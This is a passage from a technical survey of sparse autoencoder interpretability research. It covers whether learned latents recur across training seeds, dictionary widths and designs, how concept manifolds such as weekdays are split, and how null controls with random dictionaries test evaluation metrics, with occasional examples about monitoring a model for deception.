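People who take the pragmatic position, which is sensible for many purposes, still need to know what a latent tracks. A latent might detect deception in every test because the deceptive examples all contain exaggerated wording, and then miss a model that deceives in plain language. More varied tests would help expose this, but they cannot cover kinds of deception nobody has seen yet. Anyone who relies on the latent in those cases needs some other reason to think it tracks deception itself.

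## Whether the same features return when training is repeated

A random seed, unrelated to the model under study, sets an SAE's initial weights. If the latents reflect the model, a second SAE trained from a different seed should learn the same ones. This is one of the simplest invariance tests to run, but the published share of latents that recur ranges from under 2% to over 90%. The dictionaries in these studies differ a great deal, but part of the range comes from how researchers decide that two latents are the same.

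### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so the fifth latent in one dictionary may correspond to the nine-thousandth in another. Researchers usually look for partners by comparing directions. The cosine similarity of directions d and e is

cos(d, e) = (d · e) / (‖d‖ ‖e‖).

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96. In most studies, a latent counts as recurring if the other dictionary contains a latent whose cosine with it is at least 0.7. Such a match almost never occurs by chance in a large space. Random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) also rotated one dictionary at random, which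 keeps the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other, and found that no pair then reached 0.7.

The simplest procedure matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a match. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A has a cosine of 0.9 with C and 0.6 with D, while B has 0.8 with C and 0.1 with D. By nearest neighbour, A and B both match C, and both count as recurring at a threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with D and B with C, because that totals 1.4 and the alternative totals 1.0, so only B reaches the threshold. The choice seems to matter little in real dictionaries, as Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods and got almost identical sets of matched latents.

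The threshold can matter more. A cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient, because it matches directions up to about 46 degrees apart, where each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. In the drawing model's dictionaries, each trait direction is 45 degrees from the nearest animal directions, a cosine of 0.71. Every latent therefore recurs at a threshold of 0.7, with "large" counted as the same latent as "bear", but none recurs at 0.75.

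The usual threshold is still 0.7, for instance in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares five seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, fewer latents recurred in every SAE design they tried, but the ranking of the designs stayed the same. Lim and colleagues tested more directly whether matched latents are alike by correlating their strengths across tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. "Large" and "bear" would correlate at only 0.54 across the eight animals. So most matches in that study, which used the small model Pythia-70M, were probably not pairs of different features like "large" and "bear".

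### How many latents recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a stricter rule. They matched latents once by their directions and once by their encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42% of them, although both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. SAEs for the larger model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30%.

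Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no partner in any of the other eight runs. If every latent independently had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Latents must therefore differ widely in how likely they are to recur. The share found in only one run fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that does not.

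A latent can have a good label and still not recur when training is repeated. One latent in the first run was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the second run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Latents that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but many that appeared in only one run also had good labels.

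Dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents when they were wider or used more latents at once. Longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents recurred. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses.

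Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They pair the latents of two dictionaries one to one and average the cosines, ignoring their signs:

(1/n) Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|,

where n is the number of latents and d′ᵢ is the partner of dᵢ. Their best TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, scored 0.80. This conflicts less with the 42% than it seems to. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.6 to this sum but nothing to Paulo and Belrose's count. Song and colleagues also did not compare encoder weights, used dictionaries half as wide, and chose the settings for each design that gave the highest score.

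They also checked whether matched latents had similar meanings by having a language model rate the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58, about 83% of the total, averaged 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Recurrence depended strongly on how often a latent was active. The rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, and the most frequent had 0.96. This could be a problem for safety work, because a latent for an unusual kind of deception might be active too rarely to recur reliably.

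Training runs can agree poorly with each other even when they have found the right features. Song and colleagues generated artificial activations from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. They attribute this to the surplus latents, which allow many different dictionaries to fit well. The first score also uses only the best match for each of the 80 features, while the second includes all 160 latents, so the spare latents could disagree even if every run had found nearly all the true features.

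At the other extreme, a very small dictionary may leave its runs little room to differ. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) sorted a reasoning model's sentences into types using 15 latents, trained on activations averaged over each sentence. Across five seeds, 93.3% of latents had a match, with an average cosine of 0.886. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that small dictionaries agree more. But a set of 15 broad categories may recur because the sentences fall into obvious groups, much as the animals in the drawing example came from the requests. Venhoff and colleagues trained separate directions for steering because an SAE finds directions that explain variance, which may not be the ones that affect behaviour.

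### Latents that almost always or almost never recur

Two or three runs are too few to distinguish a latent that usually recurs from one that recurred by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and up to 64 active at once. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but the distribution had two peaks. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

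Stable and unstable latents respond to different kinds of text. Labels for unstable latents often describe fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, and 39% of these labels contain "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. Stable latents more often track phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related words, though one of them responds to words that start with L. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only their labels, in a test with 50 latents from each.

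To find out how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction that left out some of the latents. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. This is good evidence that stable latents matter more as a group, but weaker evidence about any particular latent, because one that tracks a rare fragment will have little effect on average even if it is important whenever the fragment appears.

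Individual unstable latents do not recur across runs, but the subspace they span, which is the set of all their weighted sums, largely does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions among the unstable latents of one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well. Different seeds may therefore divide the same subspace in different ways, as the trait and animal dictionaries divide one plane. However, the subspace is large, with an effective number of dimensions around 60% of the number in the whole activation, so we learn little about what a latent represents from knowing that it lies there.

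Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example to show that SAE latents can fail to recur across seeds even when definite features exist. Each activation was a vector of 32 numbers generated from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always recovered the other 80 features. Latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly. A latent that does not recur may therefore come from a part of the model that has features the SAE cannot separate. They acknowledge that this need not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

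With more training, the share of unstable latents in their main setup fell at first but levelled off at around 8% by 10 billion tokens. The number of latents active at once had a larger effect in Lim and colleagues' study of Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 numbers. With 64 active latents, 64% of the dictionary recurred in both of the other runs, compared with 56% at 128 and only 3% at 256. At 256, most latents were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% recurred.

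It is less clear which designs are most stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that Song and colleagues found TopK dictionaries more consistent than ReLU ones, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Differences in the number of dead latents, which are never active, may explain part of the conflict. Gerasimov and colleagues' results support Paulo and Belrose. With about 60 latents active, fewer than 1% of ReLU latents were unstable, compared with 10% for TopK. But the ReLU dictionary also described the model less well, explaining 83% of the variance in its activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

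Researchers may be able to screen for latents that will recur without doing many runs. Lim and colleagues' classifier used six statistics from a single run and ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time. The best single statistic was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. The classifier does not predict whether the model uses a latent.

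### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents can point the same way but be active on different inputs, in which case removing them may change the model's output differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this with the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three setups, Li trained five SAEs and compared 2,560 matched pairs. For each pair, Li removed one latent's contribution at a layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in output. Li then did the same with the partner from the other SAE. If the first change is δ and the second is δ′, the error is

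Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. For example, a second change in the same direction but half as large would just pass.

The share of pairs that passed was 12% at a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% at a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% at a late layer of DINOv2 with an SAE half as wide. Li also ran two controls, one that left the second SAE's directions at their random starting values and one that shuffled the partners among trained latents. No pair passed in either, so the test is hard to pass by accident. Changing the pass mark changed the percentages but not the order of the three setups.

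Every pair that passed had cosines above 0.7 for both its directions and its encoder weights, but many pairs with such cosines failed. At the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of 512 did. Li gives a formula that helps to explain this. At the layer where the removal takes place, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine of the two directions, ρ is the cosine of their strengths across the image patches, and r is the overall strength of the second latent divided by that of the first. The lowest possible value is 1 − (cρ)², which occurs when r equals cρ. Even if the two latents had exactly the same pattern of activity (ρ = 1), a pair with c = 0.7 could not get below 0.51. To reach 0.25, c would have to be at least 0.87. This error at the layer correctly predicted whether a pair would pass at the output about 99% of the time. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore too low for anyone who needs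 an edit to have the same effect in a second dictionary.

A latent with no close partner might still be spread over several latents in the other SAE. To check this, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to the first latent's contribution and removed that sum instead. In each setup, at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of weakly matched pairs passed. Recurring subspaces are therefore weaker evidence that the same features return, since two sets of latents may span the same region even though no weighted sum of one set's contributions reproduces a latent from the other. However, Li studied image models and ReLU SAEs, and the result may differ for GPT-2's TopK dictionaries.

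Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, describe what would be the reverse case, in which the latents change but their effects keep the same character. They studied small networks trained to solve physical equations, such as the one for the spread of heat. Only 1–2% of latents had a match above 0.7 in an SAE from another seed. Each SAE used between 77 and 141 latents at once to describe activations of only 128 numbers, so it was barely sparse, which may be why so few latents recurred. They also ablated latents that tracked physical quantities, and report that the size of the part of the solution affected was stable across seeds.

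The evidence that SAEs with different latents give equally localised effects is weak, because that comparison varied the seeds of the physics networks, not those of the SAEs. Patil and colleagues also report variation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads in their main results range from 0.11 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Finding stable latents or imposing stability

Researchers have proposed several ways to make dictionaries from separate training runs agree more. These methods may help the runs converge on the same latents, or they may only restrict how much the runs can differ. Greater agreement is evidence about the model only in the first case.

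Archetypal SAEs are an example of the second kind. They require each direction to be a weighted average of typical activations, which a clustering method selects before training. The dictionaries looked very stable in the original tests, but Brzozowski and Chung found that all the runs had started from the same clusters, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. When they gave each run its own random start, archetypal dictionaries ended up further apart than ordinary TopK ones. After 50 million tokens, the average gap, measured as one minus the cosine with the nearest partner, was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK.

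Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the measurement. Activations often cluster around a point far from zero, so typical activations point in roughly the same direction. For Pythia-160M, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36, but it fell to 0.002 once they subtracted the mean activation. A dictionary that stays close to typical activations can therefore look stable even when its latents have little in common.

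Another remedy adds a penalty for large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried this with TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the share of live latents that recurred rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty left about 90% of the latents dead. With 40 latents active at once, about 1,700 of 16,384 stayed live. If 35% of those recurred, that is about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 before, so the number of recurring latents may have less than doubled.

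Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their SAE with an ordinary one of that size. Their baseline was also unusually unstable. Even when latents were matched by direction alone, fewer than 10% of the baseline's latents had a match. Lim and colleagues found matches for 64% in ordinary TopK dictionaries for the same model, which had half as many latents and were trained on a billion tokens. The penalty might improve stability less in an SAE that was already fairly stable.

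Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the new dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and did about as well on several standard tests, though slightly worse on two of them. This is better evidence of stability, because each latent had already recurred in runs that started independently. However, the dictionary is stable partly because its latents were chosen for recurring. The brief training also made some latents less likely to recur, which suggests that less stable directions also help describe the activations. Selecting for recurrence probably also favours common latents over rare ones. A pooled dictionary may be a good place to look for well-supported latents, but a concept's absence from it would be poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

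### What to make of a latent that does not recur

Suppose a latent labelled "deception" appears in one run and in none of the next 95. A realist about features would lose the main reason for thinking that this latent matches a real feature. The realist could still hold that the model has a feature for deception, because the SAEs may be dividing a region with real features in different ways. But if only the region recurs, the recurrence supports a claim about the region and not the label "deception".

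The missing matches do not settle the question for someone who thinks representation requires causal use. If removing this latent's contribution changed the model's deceptive answers in the expected way and changed little else, the contribution could carry information the model uses, regardless of what other SAEs find. Gerasimov and colleagues' masking results make this less likely for an unstable latent than for a stable one, but they do not rule it out.

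People who think a dictionary reflects the analyst's choices can easily explain the missing latent, because several dictionaries may fit the activations equally well. They have more trouble explaining why half of GPT-2's latents recur in nearly every run when training starts from different random weights. They can answer that the runs used the same text, width and training objective, and usually the same data order, so the recurring latents may still come from those choices.

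## Whether the same features appear in larger dictionaries and other designs

Unlike a new seed, a larger dictionary should change which latents an SAE learns, because it has room for finer distinctions. The test is whether it refines the smaller dictionary or replaces it. For example, the "punctuation" latent splits into latents for separate marks. If together these are active on the same tokens as the old latent and make about the same contribution, the larger dictionary refines the smaller one, and "punctuation" was a true but coarse label. If the new latents overlap only partly with the old one, and no group of them matches its activity and contribution, the larger dictionary replaces the smaller one, and the old label probably reflected the smaller dictionary's width.

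A small dictionary may lack a latent for a real feature because it has too few. A latent with no successor in any larger dictionary is harder for a realist to explain.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into others. They tested completeness by "stitching", which means adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum. If the error falls, the latent is "novel" because it adds information the smaller SAE was missing. If the error rises, it is a "reconstruction" latent, because the smaller SAE already covered that information and the sum now includes it twice.

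They used cosine similarity as a shortcut for sorting thousands of latents. In GPT-2, latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and the rest tended to raise it. In Gemma-2-2B, the threshold was 0.4. They chose both thresholds after looking at the data, so the sorting is only a rule of thumb.

In a comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one (43%) had no close match in the smaller. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the gap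 between the two. Differences between training runs can explain little of the mismatch, because dictionaries of the same width matched on 94% of their latents.

Leask and colleagues had to swap in the reconstruction latents. They linked each one to every similar latent in the smaller SAE, then replaced the old latents in each linked group with the new ones. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 in stages, each time adding novel latents and then swapping groups. On average, both steps reduced the error at each stage, although single swaps generally raised it. The swaps also reduced the number of latents active at once, so the larger dictionaries represented much the same information more sparsely.

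This is good evidence that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and fairly good evidence that much of the change with width is refinement. The 768-latent dictionary was likely to be incomplete, since it had only as many latents as GPT-2's activations have dimensions. But novel latents also appeared at each later stage, and between Gemma dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. These results don't show that novel latents would stop appearing in still larger dictionaries.

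### Taking a latent apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents instead of on activations. The meta-SAE rewrites each direction as a sum of a few "meta-latents". For a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, they used 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

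The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether such lists make sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of one latent's parts and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and replacing them with that SAE's directions made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

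Many latents in a large dictionary are not atomic as directions, since a smaller set of directions partly accounts for them. But the model may not build "Einstein" out of these parts. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein. Training could also have placed a separate Einstein feature close to "scientist" because the two occur in similar texts. Removing only the "scientist" part and checking whether the model still recognises Einstein could help distinguish these cases. The meta-SAE's width is also a choice made by the experimenter, so there is no more reason to treat its parts as final than the original latents.

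### What each design can pick out

Changing an SAE's design can change which concepts it can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) traces this to σ, the encoder's last step, which moves Ex + b to the nearest point in a set of allowed vectors. The set depends on the design and determines the shape of the region where a latent is active. A latent can match a concept only if the concept's activations fit a region of that shape.

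A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the activations for "cold", "lukewarm" and "hot" lie along a line at −3, 1 and 3. Any boundary that puts "lukewarm" on the active side also puts "cold" or "hot" there, so no single latent can be active on "lukewarm" alone. TopK keeps only the k largest latents active, which gives them wedge-shaped regions that depend on angle. But because k is fixed, TopK suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues call this match between encoder and concept a duality, in which each design works well for a particular geometry and misses concepts that don't fit it.

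One test used artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. The score was F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate. In a second test, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for concepts with more dimensions.

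The researchers also built a design called SpaDE, which activates latents according to how close an activation is to learned example points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. Its best latents also scored 1 on parts of speech in small language models trained on an artificial grammar. On the image model DINOv2, it had the highest scores for all ten classes of photograph and reached 1 for some, including French horns and petrol pumps.

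These experiments strongly support the claim that designs are not interchangeable, but they favour SpaDE because their concepts exclude each other, whereas a sentence can be about Tuesday, France and a lawsuit at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves that when activations are sums of concepts, example points that cover the sums generally cannot lie close to any one of the concepts. In the paper's tests on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for five more common designs.

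The duality also affects how strong the evidence from agreement between designs is. ReLU and JumpReLU share the flat boundary, so a latent that appears under both could still result from that boundary. Agreement between ReLU and TopK is stronger evidence because it makes that explanation less likely. A latent that appears under only one design may correspond to a feature that the others cannot isolate.

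### Seven weekdays in one plane

Concept manifolds, which are curves or surfaces along which a concept's values lie, provide the clearest cases where changing a dictionary's width changes the latents but leaves something else fixed. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found one for the days of the week in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at the part of the activations each group reconstructed. For one group, the seven days formed a circle in calendar order. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift divides it into parts that are independent of each other or never occur together.

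An idealised version shows how a dictionary's width can change its features. The days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). A dictionary with four latents could use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and represent Tuesday as 0.62 times the first plus 0.78 times the second. A dictionary with seven latents could give each day its own direction.

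| | Four latents | Seven latents |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | "Sunday to Tuesday", "Tuesday to Thursday", "Wednesday to Saturday", "Friday to Sunday" | One for each day |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of active latents | 1.86 | 1 |
| Average total strength | 1.27 | 1 |
| Space the latents span | The plane of the circle | The plane of the circle |

The sparsity penalty favours seven latents if the dictionary has room for them. With only four latents, rotating all the directions by 20 degrees would still give a perfect reconstruction, but the label "Sunday to Tuesday" would become "Sunday to Wednesday". All of these labels are accurate, but they depend on the dictionary as well as the model. The plane and the arrangement of the days within it are the same in every case.

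If a concept fills the whole circle, splitting can continue past seven. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from all around a circle. With more latents, the SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs, which is known as tiling, and the loss kept falling slightly. Tiling could use up latents that would otherwise go to rarer features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because most of the other latents went to a single common manifold. However, when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could be strongly or weakly present, extra latents stopped helping at about twice the number of dimensions, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues think this case is more realistic but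 leave open which one applies to real models.

Dictionary size hardly affects how latents divide up at least one real manifold. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the number of characters in a line of text, which it uses to determine when to start a new line. The study used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten latents covered overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters, along a curve that lay almost entirely in six dimensions. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve in nearly the same way, perhaps because the curve has a fixed end at the start of the line. Some latents still split, for example into latents that covered the same range of counts but responded more strongly to lines of different widths.

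### What stays the same across dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues looked for manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B, including weekdays, years, colours and temperatures, and compared SAEs of five designs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. In the ideal case, called capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, with about as many latents as it has dimensions. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch, where the others are inactive. The SAEs mostly fell between these cases, in a pattern called dilution, with many overlapping latents covering each stretch. For years, some latents were active on a particular last digit, while others tracked the decade. A researcher who read the label of only one of these latents would have little idea that the years form a single curve.

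Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs and found that the directions of the latents agreed only weakly, but their patterns of activity along a particular manifold agreed strongly. They suggest that latents may also fail to recur across seeds because different sets of latents can cover the same manifold.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because any SAE that reconstructs activations well has to preserve their shape. Several good SAEs will therefore all show a circle that is already there. Bhalla and colleagues provide better support by finding the circle without an SAE, in the directions of greatest variance in the activations themselves. The claim is also much more specific than the one about recurring subspaces in GPT-2, since a plane takes up only two of Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

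Finding the family of latents that belongs to a manifold is also difficult. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by direction, but latents for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success by modelling which latents tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for the activity of all the others. They recovered the families for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for measurement error in scientific text. They still consider the method unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

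Making a dictionary larger may not eliminate its error. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 public SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma models. The geometry of a layer's activations helped to predict how quickly the error fell as dictionaries grew. In tests on artificial manifolds, which allowed one property to be varied at a time, greater curvature left a larger error even in the largest dictionaries tested.

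### Wording the label

Finding that a model's weekday activations form a circle does not show that the points between days have meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday means Monday night in Llama 3.1 8B. Mentioning a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, with little change near each day. The evidence therefore favours seven separate states arranged in a circle, though colours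 or temperatures may behave differently.

A careful label for one latent specifies the dictionary and the range the latent covers, such as "active mainly on Tuesday in this 32,768-latent TopK dictionary, as part of a family for weekdays". A claim about the model should describe what stays the same when the dictionary changes, such as "at this layer, the seven weekdays lie in a circle in one plane". A claim about a single latent becomes more reasonable if the same latent appears at every width, as the character-count latents did at three widths, and under designs with different geometries.

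In a larger dictionary, a "deception" latent might be replaced by latents for bluffing, flattery and false promises. If those latents together serve the same function as the original, "deception" is a label for the group, and someone monitoring the model for deception has to track all of them. Tracking only the latent closest to the original could catch bluffing but miss false promises.

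## Whether the tests can tell trained dictionaries from random ones

Passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. Researchers can estimate how often artefacts pass by using a null control, which means running the same test on something that lacks the property in question but is otherwise as similar as possible. In one brain imaging study, for example, researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity when they did not correct for the number of comparisons.

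Researchers can randomise part of an SAE's dictionary to check whether a score depends on what the SAE has learned. They can also randomise the model to check whether the score depends on what the model has learned.

### Known features that SAEs miss

Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

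In one setting, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. These three designs still explained about 67% of the variance. In the other, more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

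The low percentages are less serious than they look, because they count rare and common features equally. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE that finds only common features can therefore describe much of what usually happens. But it would be a poor tool for finding an unusual kind of deception, and its explained variance would not show this.

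The features in this experiment appeared independently of one another, which is unrealistic. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three controls:

- In the frozen-decoder control, the latents' directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns when each latent should be active.
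- In the soft-frozen control, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the frozen-encoder control, the encoder's weights stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds for activity and the directions.

They gave each SAE several tests. For probing, they picked the latent, or the five latents, that best distinguished a concept such as a profession or a language, and trained a classifier on them. Guessing would score 0.50. For causal editing, they swapped latent values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". An ideal edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active at once:

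| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Language models also labeled 200 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and scored the labels. The trained SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. Some latents in the controls had quite abstract labels, such as one for words that express kindness.

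According to the paper's summary, the controls match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single control matched the trained SAE on all three. The 0.69 in probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse at editing, and the 0.73 in editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing, especially with five latents. The summary does not identify the control that scored 0.87.

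Korznikov and colleagues also compared the SAEs at another layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, with three seeds each. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. So "match" is too strong a word, although many of the gaps are small. Also, with only three runs on each side, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

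The controls did about as well with the TopK design as with the others. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK succeeded on artificial data because that data was simple. But they also argue that these scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features, so similar scores are not proof that TopK missed them. They do describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

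### What the controls can still learn

A control only tests the part of the dictionary it randomises. The encoder determines which inputs activate a latent, and label and probing scores depend on that. The frozen-decoder control trains its encoder freely, so its good probing score is unsurprising. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) showed this directly by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. The probing and label scores stayed the same, while the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

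The frozen encoder is a better control for labels and probing. About 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7. Suppose none of its latents matches a feature, and a latent that does match a feature has a 90% chance of scoring above 0.7. If a latent had a 25% chance of matching a feature before it was scored, a score above 0.7 would raise that chance to 50%. A high score is therefore some evidence for a label, but not enough to rely on it.

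The soft-frozen control can learn a lot. Keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, so up to 36% of its squared length can be new. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. If it turns towards the feature as far as the rule allows, the cosine rises to about 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of matching a given feature at 0.8, but a latent that falls short of 0.8 can still carry a lot of information about the feature.

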